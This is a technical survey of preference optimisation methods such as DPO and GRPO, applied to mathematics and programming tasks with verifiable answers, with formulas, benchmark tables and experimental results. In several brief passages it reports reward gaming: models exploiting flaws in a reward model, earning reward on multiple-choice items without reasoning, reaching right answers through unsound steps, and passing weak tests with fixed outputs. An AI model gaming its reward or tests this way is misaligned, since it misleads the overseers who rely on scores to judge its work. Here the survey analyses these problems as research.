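# Reasoning and Programming Tasks with Checkable Answers as Tests of Preference Optimisation

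## Preference training and tasks whose answers can be checked

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons. A person or a program marks the better of two responses to a prompt, and training makes the model more likely to write responses of that kind. This stage usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate a smaller set of good responses. Developers first used comparisons to make models more helpful and less harmful in conversation, where people often disagree about which answer is better. Researchers have since tried the same methods on mathematics problems, programming exercises, formal proofs and logic puzzles, where a program can check the answers.

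Such a program is a verifier. It may compare a model's final answer with a reference answer, run the model's code on a suite of tests, or check a formal proof line by line. The resulting score does not depend on anyone's taste. Much of the research on these tasks concerns whether a higher score means that the model has become better at anything besides the task.

### From samples to pairs

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to the question of how many positive divisors 72 has, and two of them end in the correct answer, 12. Each correct solution can be the chosen response against each of the six wrong ones, which gives 2 × 6 = 12 possible preference pairs. In general, c correct solutions among n give c(n − c) pairs. Eight samples allow at most 16 pairs, when four are correct. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, there are no pairs, because each pair needs one correct and one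 wrong solution.

Problems often yield no preference pair because the model's sampled responses are all correct or all incorrect. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, built pairs from NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems with reference answers. They drew the chosen response at random from the correct samples and the rejected one from the incorrect samples. They skipped problems that offered no pair, which removed roughly half of each batch. A set of pairs labelled by a verifier therefore contains only problems that one particular model solves in some attempts but not in others.

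### The DPO loss

The best-known way to train on pairs is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)\big),\qquad \hat r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

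Here x is the prompt, y_w the chosen response ("w" for winning) and y_l the rejected one ("l" for losing). 𝒟 is the dataset of these triples and |𝒟| is the number of triples, so the loss is an average over all pairs. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters θ, assigns to the whole response y. π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model from which training starts. The implied reward r̂(y) is positive when the trained model is more likely than the reference model to write y. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that sets how strongly the loss keeps the trained model close to the reference model.

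The formula comes from an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). There, developers first fit a reward model r(x, y) to human comparisons. They then look for the policy, meaning the language model seen as a chooser of responses, that earns the highest average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model, a measure of how far the two probability distributions have drifted apart. That problem has an exact solution:

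$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so the solution is impractical to compute directly. But rearranging the equation gives the reward as r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, the probability that y_w beats y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels in the subtraction. The remaining expression contains only the two language models, and fitting it to the data by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

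In each training step, a pair is weighted by βσ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)), so pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order count most. At the start, π_θ equals π_ref, so the difference is zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses, so it can fall even as the model becomes less likely to write the correct solution. Suppose β is 0.1 and, during training, the log-probability of the correct solution falls by 2 while that of the wrong one falls by 12. The loss drops from 0.69 to 0.31, but the model is now about seven times less likely to write that correct solution. Some later work on reasoning adds a term for the likelihood of the chosen response to prevent this. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, constructed a case with three possible responses and a single comparison,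 between the first and the second. A policy that gives the first response a probability of 0.1, the second 0 and the third 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, even though the third response appears nowhere in the data and the reference model would never produce it. A low loss on the pairs therefore does not prove that the model solves more problems, so someone has to sample new answers and check them.

### KTO, PPO, GRPO and reinforcement learning from a verifier

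Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), trains on single responses labelled good or bad, so it needs no pairs. The loss compares a response's log-ratio, log(π_θ/π_ref), with a reference point, an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from its reference model. It pushes good responses above that point and bad ones below it. The gain levels off in both directions, as in Kahneman and Tversky's account of human decisions, so examples very far from the reference point hardly affect training. A verifier's verdicts fit this format directly, so the eight solutions above give eight training examples, and would do so even if all eight were correct.

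Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a general reinforcement learning method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) first tested on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. When applied to a language model, PPO samples responses from the current model, scores them, and uses a second network, the value model, to predict the expected score. The advantage is the actual score minus the predicted one. Training raises the probability of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model writes one at a time) that have a positive advantage. To keep a single batch from changing the model too much, PPO stops rewarding changes in a token's probability beyond a fixed limit, such as 20 per cent in either direction.

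Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same question and takes the group's own average as the expectation. With rewards r_1 to r_G the advantage of response i is

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In the divisor problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight solutions are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing. Such a group would also yield no pair for DPO.

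The source of the reward is a separate choice. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model trained on judgments of whether answers were correct. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that rewards a response only if a verifier finds it correct. Its recipe for a family of open models applies SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order.

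GRPO is an alternative to preference optimisation, not a form of it. DPO trains on existing comparisons between responses, which can come from any model at any time, without scoring either response. GRPO samples responses from the current version of the model being trained and requires a score for each one.

The difference between DPO and GRPO is arguably smaller than it looks. Suppose m of K responses are correct and n are wrong, and ignore PPO's limit on the size of a change. The GRPO update is then √(mn)/K times the result of taking the average direction that makes the correct responses more likely minus the average direction that makes the wrong ones more likely. This result equals the average difference over all mn pairs of a correct and a wrong response, which in the running example are the same 12 pairs as before. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites the GRPO objective as a contrast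 over such pairs, and *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) concludes that DPO and GRPO are equivalent "up to positive weighting".

However, any procedure that makes correct responses more likely and wrong ones less likely arguably has the same form, and such methods differ mostly in their weights. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) illustrates this with four responses whose rewards are 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If the group holds only the first two, their GRPO advantages differ by 2.0. Adding the other two shrinks that gap to about 0.9. The gap also depends on the rest of the group when rewards are simply right or wrong. In a group of eight, the gap between a correct and a wrong solution is 2.0 when half are correct and 2.3 when a quarter are. In DPO, the margin between two responses depends only on those two and the prompt. A finding about GRPO on mathematics problems is therefore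 a reason to expect something similar of DPO, but confirming it would require running both.

### Why research moved to checked answers

None of the three tasks in the first DPO experiments had a checkable answer in the sense used here. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, summarise Reddit posts, and reply to a single message in a dialogue. For the reviews, a sentiment classifier both labelled the preference pairs and scored the results, so the experimenters knew the true reward and could show that DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO for the same drift from the reference model. They had no known reward for the other two tasks, so they used GPT-4 to judge which of two texts was better. By that measure, DPO's summaries beat the human-written reference summaries about 61 per cent of the time, and PPO's did so 57 per cent of the time.

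Those percentages depend on the wording of the judge's prompt. In a check against human raters, the researchers compared DPO's summaries with PPO's. DPO won 47 per cent of comparisons when the prompt asked GPT-4 only which summary covered the important information better, and 54 per cent when it also asked about concision. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time, but two humans agreed with each other in only 65 per cent of cases on this comparison. A four-point gap between two training methods is hard to interpret under these conditions.

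A task with a reference answer doesn't need a judge to score responses. It also doesn't need a learned reward model, which can go wrong, because, as Xu and colleagues point out, the true reward is known. They extended their comparison of PPO and DPO from dialogue to programming contests. Lanchantin and colleagues cite earlier findings that models trained against a reward model of human preferences can learn to exploit its flaws and then do badly on problems with definite answers. A program can also label thousands of new samples by matching them against reference answers, faster than any panel of raters could.

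Multi-step problems also expose a known weakness of DPO. The loss treats a response as one unit, so a single mistake in a long chain of reasoning counts against the entire chain, including the correct steps, as Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. This is easier to see in a ten-line calculation with an error in line nine than in a film review.

### Labelling, measuring and looking for side effects

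The same dataset can do quite different jobs in an experiment, and a score means something different in each.

When a task's answers can be checked, a verifier can label the training data in place of a human rater, as in the NuminaMath pairs above. Lanchantin and colleagues removed proof questions, which an answer matcher cannot judge, and synthetic problems, whose stored answers may be wrong. They also removed multiple-choice questions, because a model can earn the reward by picking an option without any useful reasoning. Of the remaining problems, they kept 1,980 for validation and 1,980 for testing. They used a matcher that treats equivalent forms, such as 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5, as the same answer.

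A task can also test the skill that training targeted. The reinforcement learning in *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions related to two datasets, GSM8K and MATH, and the trained model then correctly answered 88.2 per cent of the GSM8K test questions and 51.7 per cent of those in MATH. The researchers class these two as in-domain tests and all their other benchmarks as out-of-domain. This is the right way to report them, because the test questions are new but similar to the training questions. A test can lose its independence more subtly when developers try many recipes and keep the one with the best score, because this fits their choices to the benchmark even if no test question enters the training data. Lambert and colleagues guarded against this by dividing their benchmarks into a development set and an unseen set, and not looking at the unseen scores while making decisions. The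 development set included MATH and the programming benchmark HumanEval, and the unseen set used a different mathematics collection and BigCodeBench in their place.

Finally, a checkable task can show how training for another purpose has changed a model. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a set of preferences over general chat responses, then tested it on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems. The SFT model scored 39.0, the DPO model 40.0 and the KTO model 53.5. On HumanEval the three hardly differed (30.1, 30.1 and 30.9). KTO's arithmetic gain is large but sensitive to settings. Changing only β or the weight on good examples moved its score between 43 and 54, and the comparison includes only one setting for DPO.

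Preference training can also have harmful side effects. In the largest *Tülu 3* model, with 405 billion parameters, the DPO stage used preferences over chat and instruction-following. It raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat responses, from 30.4 to 49.8, but MATH fell from 63.4 to 59.9. GSM8K, which has easier problems, rose slightly from 93.6 to 94.2, so testing mathematics on GSM8K alone would not have revealed the loss. The RLVR stage that followed raised MATH to 67.3. Lambert and colleagues drew some of the RLVR problems from the training questions of GSM8K and MATH, so this later gain reflects direct training on the skill rather than a side effect.

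### The tasks in common use

Most experiments draw on the same few datasets. The largest is more than a hundred times the size of the smallest, and the reference answers come from sources including exam boards, crowd workers and computer programs.

| Task | Test items | Form of a solution | Verifier | Origin of reference answers or tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | Worked solution ending in a number | Answer matcher | Hired writers composed the problems and solutions |
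| MATH | 5,000 | Worked solution ending in a number or expression | Answer matcher that allows for equivalent forms | Published solutions to school mathematics competitions |
| MATH-500 | 500 | As in MATH | As in MATH | A subset of the MATH test problems |
| AIME | 30 a year, in two papers | Whole number from 0 to 999 | Exact match | Official key of the American competition |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | One option, usually out of four | Match with the keyed option | School science examinations |
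| HumanEval | 164 | Body of a Python function | Unit tests | OpenAI researchers wrote problems and tests by hand |
| MBPP | 500 | Short Python function | Three tests per problem | Crowd workers wrote problems, solutions and tests |
| APPS | 5,000 | Python function or whole program | Input-output tests | Programming-practice and contest websites |
| CodeContests | 165 | Whole program | Input-output tests | Contest tests, plus altered inputs whose outputs come from correct submissions |
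| LiveCodeBench | Grows by release; 1,055 in the sixth | Function or whole program | Input-output tests | Recent contest problems; tests from the sites or from generators |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 | Python function that calls software libraries | Unit tests | Drafts by a language model, revised by programmers |
| miniF2F | 244 | Formal proof | Proof checker, such as Lean | People formalised competition and textbook statements; the checker needs no stored proof |
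| Generated puzzles | As many as the experimenter wants | Number, filled grid or list of assignments | Rule checker or exact match | The program that generates the puzzle also computes its solution |

Models already score so close to the maximum on GSM8K and HumanEval that little room remains to show an improvement. Among the models that Lambert and colleagues compared, Llama 3.1 405B Instruct scored 95.4 on GSM8K and solved 95.9 per cent of HumanEval's 164 problems within ten attempts, which leaves about seven unsolved. The DPO and RLVR stages of the 405-billion-parameter *Tülu 3* scored 97.2 and 95.9 on HumanEval, a difference of about two problems.

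Other tasks in the table still leave room for improvement for the small models used in many training experiments. *F-GRPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of GRPO, lists scores for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, after ordinary GRPO training. A single attempt succeeds on 75.8 per cent of MATH-500, 15.0 per cent of the 2024 AIME, 6.7 per cent of the 2025 AIME and 7.9 per cent of SynLogic, a collection of generated logic puzzles. The leading models of 2026 are far stronger, so these scores show room for improvement only for small models. AIME scores are also imprecise because each year's set has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points. For a model that can solve about half of such problems, the selection of those 30 gives a standard error of about nine points, and drawing more samples per problem does not reduce it.

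### Scoring several samples

A model that samples its answers at random may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so a score has to specify how many attempts count. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Experimenters estimate it from a larger number n of samples, of which c are correct:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

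The fraction is the share of possible selections of k samples that contain only wrong answers. For the divisor problem, n is 8 and c is 2, so pass@1 is 2/8 = 0.25. With four attempts, there are C(8,4) = 70 possible selections, of which C(6,4) = 15 contain no correct answer, so pass@4 for the same model is 1 − 15/70 = 0.79.

Majority vote takes the most frequent final answer among the samples and checks only that one. Suppose the six wrong solutions end in 10 three times, in 8 twice and in 9 once. Then the vote goes to 10 and the problem counts as failed. If the six wrong solutions had ended in six different numbers, the two correct ones would have won with the same pass@1 of 0.25. Majority vote thus depends on whether a model's wrong answers match. A user can take a majority vote without knowing the answer, whereas a high pass@k helps in practice only if a verifier is available to pick out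 the correct sample.

The choice of k, the number of attempts per problem, can decide which training method looks better. On a set of olympiad problems in *F-GRPO*, ordinary GRPO scores slightly higher than the new variant with one attempt (37.8 to 37.5), but the variant leads with 32 attempts (62.0 to 59.6).

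## School mathematics and science questions with known answers

Early attempts to repeat DPO over several rounds improved chat models but did little for reasoning, and sometimes made it worse. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) obtained large gains in reasoning after making two changes, in a method they called Iterative RPO (*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*). They used reference answers, rather than a reward model, to choose the winning response in each pair, and they added a term to the loss for the likelihood of that response. In their history of training on checked answers, Lanchantin and colleagues list Iterative RPO before *Tülu 3* and DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model that learned to reason at length through large-scale GRPO.

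### Four rounds on GSM8K

The starting model was Llama-2-70B-Chat, an open chat model with 70 billion parameters. For each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems, the researchers sampled 30 worked solutions, each ending in a clearly marked final answer. A program sorted each solution as correct or incorrect by comparing only its final answer with the reference answer. The researchers then added each problem's human-written solution to the correct set, so that even a problem the model never solved had one candidate for the chosen response.

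Each problem supplied ten pairs, formed by going down the lists of correct and wrong solutions together and returning to the top of any list that ran out. With 25 correct solutions and 6 wrong ones, for example, the first ten correct solutions are paired with the six wrong ones, four of which are used twice. Problems with no wrong solutions were excluded. Each round produced between 55,000 and 60,000 pairs.

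Training ran for at most 5,000 steps of 16 pairs each. The researchers set aside 1,000 training problems to choose the number of steps, then retrained for that many steps with those problems included. The new model wrote the solutions for the next round and served as that round's reference model. In the third and fourth rounds, they raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3, which makes the choice of each token more random. By then the model solved most of the problems, and they hoped to collect enough mistakes this way.

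Generating thirty samples per problem takes a lot of computation, and a similar experiment suggests that fewer would work almost as well. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) trained models that can run Python code while solving a problem. Six samples per problem covered 60 per cent of the training problems, 12 covered 83 per cent and 30 covered 92.5 per cent, but final GSM8K accuracy rose only from 82.0 to 83.5 to 83.9 per cent.

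### Results and baselines

Pang and colleagues repeated the procedure on MATH and on ARC-Challenge, for three rounds each. ARC has no human-written reasoning, so a question that the model never answered correctly produced no pairs. The number of ARC pairs also fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 to 5,000 as the model made fewer mistakes. The scores below are the percentages of test questions the model answered correctly when it gave one answer to each.

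| Training of Llama-2-70B-Chat | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on human solutions | 63.5 | not reported | not reported |
| SFT on chosen solutions (one round of STaR) | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| Plain DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Plain DPO after SFT on chosen solutions | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| Iterative RPO, round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Iterative RPO, round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
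| Iterative RPO, round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| Iterative RPO, round 4 | 81.6 | not run | not run |

The first round of training raised accuracy on GSM8K by 17.5 points. The fourth raised it by only 0.5, which is about seven test questions and well within sampling error. Repeating the training did help before then. A second round with newly sampled solutions brought accuracy to 78.0%, whereas doubling the number of pairs in the first round brought it to 74.8%.

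STaR (Self-Taught Reasoning), which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the most informative baseline. It samples solutions, keeps those with correct final answers, fine-tunes the model on them and repeats. It uses the same verifier as Iterative RPO but learns nothing from wrong solutions. The fair comparison is after one round, when STaR scored 65.2 and Iterative RPO scored 73.1. Iterative RPO reached 81.6 after four rounds, but Pang and colleagues did not run STaR for that many, so it is unclear how much closer to 81.6 it would have come.

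The eight-point difference may exist because SFT on correct solutions also made the wrong ones more likely. Pang and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of correct and wrong solutions rose almost together during training, which is unsurprising because the same model wrote both solutions to each problem and much of the text will be alike. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* found a similar advantage for methods that use wrong solutions. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on correct solutions alone raised its GSM8K score from 77.5 to 79.2, while a version of DPO adapted to code execution reached 81.5 after one round and 83.9 after three.

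Some of the gain was achievable without training. A majority vote over 32 samples from the untrained Llama model scored 70.7 on GSM8K, close to the 73.1 that a single answer scored after one round of training. Voting after the fourth round reached 88.7, so training also changed which answers were most common. The Gemma experiment also measured pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k samples. Preference training raised it only when k was small, and beyond 16 samples the trained and untrained models scored about the same. This suggests that training made models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

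### The likelihood term

Plain DPO on the first round's GSM8K pairs scored 61.8, which is 11.3 points below the same training with the extra term. For one pair, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

The second part, weighted by a constant α, is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the chosen solution divided by its length in tokens, |y_w|. SFT minimises the same kind of quantity. The researchers tried four values of α between 0.25 and 2 and settled on 1, with β at 0.1 on GSM8K.

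The term is there because the DPO loss can fall even as the correct solution becomes less likely. If the chosen solution loses 5 nats (units of the natural logarithm) of log-probability and the rejected one loses 25, the margin between their implied rewards grows from 0 to 2 when β is 0.1. The DPO loss then falls from 0.693 to 0.127, although the model is about 148 times less likely to write the correct solution.

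This outcome is still possible with the extra NLL term. If the chosen solution has 100 tokens, losing 5 nats adds only 0.05 to the total loss, far less than the 0.566 reduction in the DPO part. The NLL term works by adding a small, steady upward pull on the chosen solution. At the start, the DPO part pulls the chosen log-probability up with a weight of β/2 = 0.05 and pushes the rejected one down with the same weight. The NLL term adds 1/100 = 0.01 to the upward pull alone. Once the margin reaches 2, the two DPO weights have shrunk to about 0.012, while the extra pull is still 0.01. At a margin of 4, the DPO weights are below 0.002, and the update is mostly ordinary SFT on the chosen solution. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) warns more generally that with a fixed α, the likelihood term increasingly dominates and the risk of overfitting grows.

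The chosen solution can lose probability even though DPO always pushes it up, because DPO also pushes the rejected solution down, and both pushes act on the same parameters. A change that makes the rejected solution less likely can therefore make a similar chosen solution less likely too. *ChainPrune* (2026) calls this gradient entanglement and explains that the NLL term helps by strengthening the upward push on the chosen response without strengthening the downward push on the rejected one. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) derives the same loss from a constrained problem, in which DPO must keep the average log-probability of chosen responses above a lower limit. With α fixed in advance, as in Iterative RPO, the term acts more like a penalty for losing probability than a strict lower limit.

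The measurements of Pang and colleagues only partly support the explanation that plain DPO did badly because it lowered the probability of chosen solutions. On GSM8K, plain DPO did lower their log-probability, especially when training started from the SFT model, and adding the term made it rise. On MATH and ARC, plain DPO raised it slightly. Yet plain DPO on MATH scored no better than the untrained model, and when it started from an SFT model that scored 16.8, it ended at 10.5, so something other than falling probability must have contributed. On ARC, the best plain DPO run came within 1.3 points (about 15 of 1,172 questions) of the first round of Iterative RPO, so ARC offers little evidence that the term is necessary.

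### Later evidence on falling probabilities

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the effect likelihood displacement and reproduced it with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. Variants with the same meaning, such as "yes", became more likely, and they describe such cases as benign. But when they trained the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely, which they call catastrophic.

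A school mathematics problem has many correct solutions that differ only in wording. Accuracy doesn't fall if probability moves from one of these to another, only if it moves to solutions with wrong answers. The log-probability of the chosen solution doesn't show which has happened.

In Razin and colleagues' theory, displacement grows with the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses. They tested a remedy on training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests, where plain DPO had cut the refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses prevented this drop more effectively than adding a likelihood term. The result suggests that choosing pairs more carefully might also help in mathematics, though this experiment did not test that.

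Other experiments found that the fall persists. In the main setting of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63 per cent of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. With the paper's alternative loss, SquareDPO, the figure was 4.21 per cent. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found lower average likelihoods on test data as well, so the effect is not confined to the training pairs. In the DPO runs of *Surgical Post-Training* (2026), the implied reward of chosen responses stopped growing in the later stages, while that of rejected ones dropped sharply. The paper concludes that a relative ranking is not enough for reasoning tasks, because an answer has to be correct, not just better than another.

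### Whether the extra term is necessary

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* reports the clearest evidence against always using the NLL term. When its Gemma model had already gone through three passes of SFT on mathematics solutions, adding the term to preference training lowered GSM8K from 83.9 to 81.7 and MATH from 51.2 to 49.5. After only 100 steps of SFT, adding it raised GSM8K from 57.8 to 61.0 and MATH from 27.9 to 30.1. The paper concludes that the term is useful when the starting model has learned too little from SFT, and notes that Pang and colleagues started from a general chat model without fine-tuning it on the task.

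This explanation doesn't fully fit the original results. Pang and colleagues also started from a model trained with SFT on the chosen solutions, and the term still made a difference of almost 13 points (73.1 against 60.3). That model had received less SFT than the Gemma model, so the two findings may be compatible, but neither experiment shows how much SFT is enough.

Late in training in the Gemma experiment, the average log-probability of chosen responses was −126 with the term and −166 without it. The term had raised the likelihood of chosen responses, as intended, but the model was less accurate. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found something similar on general prompts, with a reward model as judge. Higher likelihood for preferred responses did not reliably lead to more wins, and slightly lower likelihood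 was associated with more varied output.

Lanchantin and colleagues added the term to versions of DPO that draw new samples during training, and saw no benefit on mathematics problems. They point out that the log-probability of chosen responses hardly fell in their runs, so the term had little to correct. *Building Math Agents* likewise credits newly drawn samples, along with a small learning rate (the size of each training step), for keeping plain DPO stable. Its models' reasoning collapsed after a few steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but accuracy improved at 2 or 4 × 10⁻⁷. Pang and colleagues had used 7 × 10⁻⁷.

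However, the term can still help when responses are sampled from the model during training, as Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) found in *GroupDPO*. For Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, it raised plain DPO's average score on six mathematics tests from 43.5 to 45.7. Four related losses that compare whole groups of responses gained between 0.7 and 3.2 points. Several runs without the term improved at first and then collapsed. The scores probably understate this problem because they come from each run's best checkpoint on the mathematics tests, so a run that collapsed was scored at its earlier peak.

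Leng and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the rate at which the Gemma models failed. Large training steps may therefore make the term necessary, but the experiments also differ in model, in β and in how they adjust for response length. An experiment that varied only the learning rate, with and without the term, would be more convincing. The term is easy to add or remove because it is a single setting in TRL, a software library for training language models (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

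### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Iterative RPO treats a solution as correct if its final answer matches the known one, so the chosen response can contain flawed reasoning. The risk is greatest on ARC, where most questions have four options. A model guessing at random would be right about 7 or 8 times in 30 samples, and its chance of at least one correct guess is 1 − 0.75³⁰, or more than 99.9 per cent. Almost every question would therefore supply a chosen response even if the model knew no science. Correct guesses are much rarer on GSM8K, where the answer is a number.

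Pang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that the method seems robust to it, since ARC accuracy still rose. Higher accuracy is weak evidence about the reasoning, because the ARC test also checks only the chosen option. A model that had learned to eliminate implausible options and then write an unsound justification would score just as well.

A model can also make errors and still reach the right numerical answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorted examples from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by hand. In one type, the model finds x = −5 instead of x = 5, but the problem asks for |x|, so the answer is right. In another, the model performs an operation, such as dividing or taking a root, without checking that it is allowed, but this happens not to affect the answer. An unsound method may also give the right number by coincidence.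 The "miracle steps" of the title are unjustified jumps from a confused derivation to the correct result.

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that larger models also give right answers with faulty reasoning, which it calls "false positives". Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered one AIME problem correctly without showing any intermediate calculation. In another example, a model assumed three values of an unknown function without justification and still reached the right answer. On AIME, false positives were considerably more common among general models than among models specialised in mathematics.

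How common flawed solutions appear depends on the definition of a flaw. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) instructs its automated judge to count a solution as flawed if any step is invalid or unsupported, and lists skipped steps alongside logical errors and random guesses. A competent solver's solution could therefore count as flawed because it leaves out an obvious line. Conversely, Iterative RPO rejects an otherwise sound solution for one slip in the last line. Labelling individual steps addresses both problems but requires a more complicated verifier.

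### From these scores to current practice

All the training methods started from the same model and used the same training problems, so the differences on GSM8K and MATH are good evidence that learning from wrong solutions, with the likelihood term, worked better for this model. But the training and test questions came from the same datasets, so the results are weak evidence about performance on unfamiliar kinds of question. Even altered versions of GSM8K questions would be a harder test.

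These scores are now out of date, especially those on MATH. In 2024, Pang and colleagues could compare their 81.6 on GSM8K with 92.0 for GPT-4, 57.1 for GPT-3.5, and 82.3 for MetaMath, a model of the same size and family that trained on additional problems. Their 70-billion-parameter model reached 20.8 on MATH by the end of training, whereas the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model used by Lanchantin and colleagues scored 47.4 on the MATH-500 subset before any further training. Leng and colleagues report 85.4 on MATH-500 for their 4-billion-parameter model after DPO with the likelihood term.

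Researchers now usually start from such newer models and train on larger or harder collections, such as NuminaMath or DAPO-Math-17k. They test on AIME and olympiad problems as well as MATH-500. Many use online DPO or GRPO to draw new samples throughout training instead of collecting one large batch per round. The labelling rule has changed less. Lanchantin et al. and Leng et al. both still sort mathematics solutions by the final answer alone.

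## Competitive programming with test suites

A verifier for code runs the whole program, whereas a mathematics verifier usually compares only a solution's final answer. On programming-contest problems, Xu and colleagues found that PPO improved models that had been trained only by SFT, while DPO made them worse. The two methods differed in more than their loss functions, so the losses alone may not explain these results.

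### Running a program against tests

A test is an input together with the expected output. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) presents APPS, a collection of problems from programming websites. The problems come in two formats. In one, the model completes a function, and the test program calls it and compares the value it returns with the expected output. In the other, the model writes a whole program that reads text and prints an answer. One problem is to count how many substrings of a string of digits form an even number. For 1234, the correct output is 6 (2, 4, 12, 34, 234 and 1234).

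*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the CodeContests dataset, built for AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests. Its judge ignores capitals and spacing and treats two numbers as equal if they differ by less than 0.00001. About a quarter of the validation problems allow several correct outputs. For these, the judge accepts only the output that most human solutions produce, so some correct programs fail. The judge also enforces each contest's time and memory limits. A program that examines every substring could therefore solve a short input but run out of time on a very long one.

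Contest problems come with public tests, which are small examples in the problem statement, and hidden tests, which the contest site runs on each submission. Problems in the CodeContests test split have on average 1.7 public tests, 9.4 hidden tests and 193 more that Li and colleagues generated by altering existing inputs. In one problem, Backspace, a program must decide whether someone typing one string could produce another by pressing backspace in place of some letters. The public test has four short cases, so a program could pass it by printing yes, no, no and yes without reading the input. The hidden tests use longer strings and over a hundred more cases, but wrong programs can still pass a weak test suite.

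### Ten submissions from a thousand samples

Contests penalise wrong submissions, so a fair comparison with human competitors has to limit how many programs a model may submit. Li and colleagues therefore report n@k (Xu and colleagues write k@n), where the model writes k programs and submits at most n of them, chosen using only what a competitor would know. In 10@1k, the model writes 1,000 programs, a filter discards those that fail the public tests, and up to ten of the rest go to the hidden tests. The problem counts as solved if any of them passes every test.

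Suppose 20 of the 1,000 programs pass the public tests and 5 of those 20 are fully correct. Ten programs drawn at random from the 20 include at least one correct program with probability

$$1-\binom{15}{10}\Big/\binom{20}{10}\approx 0.98$$

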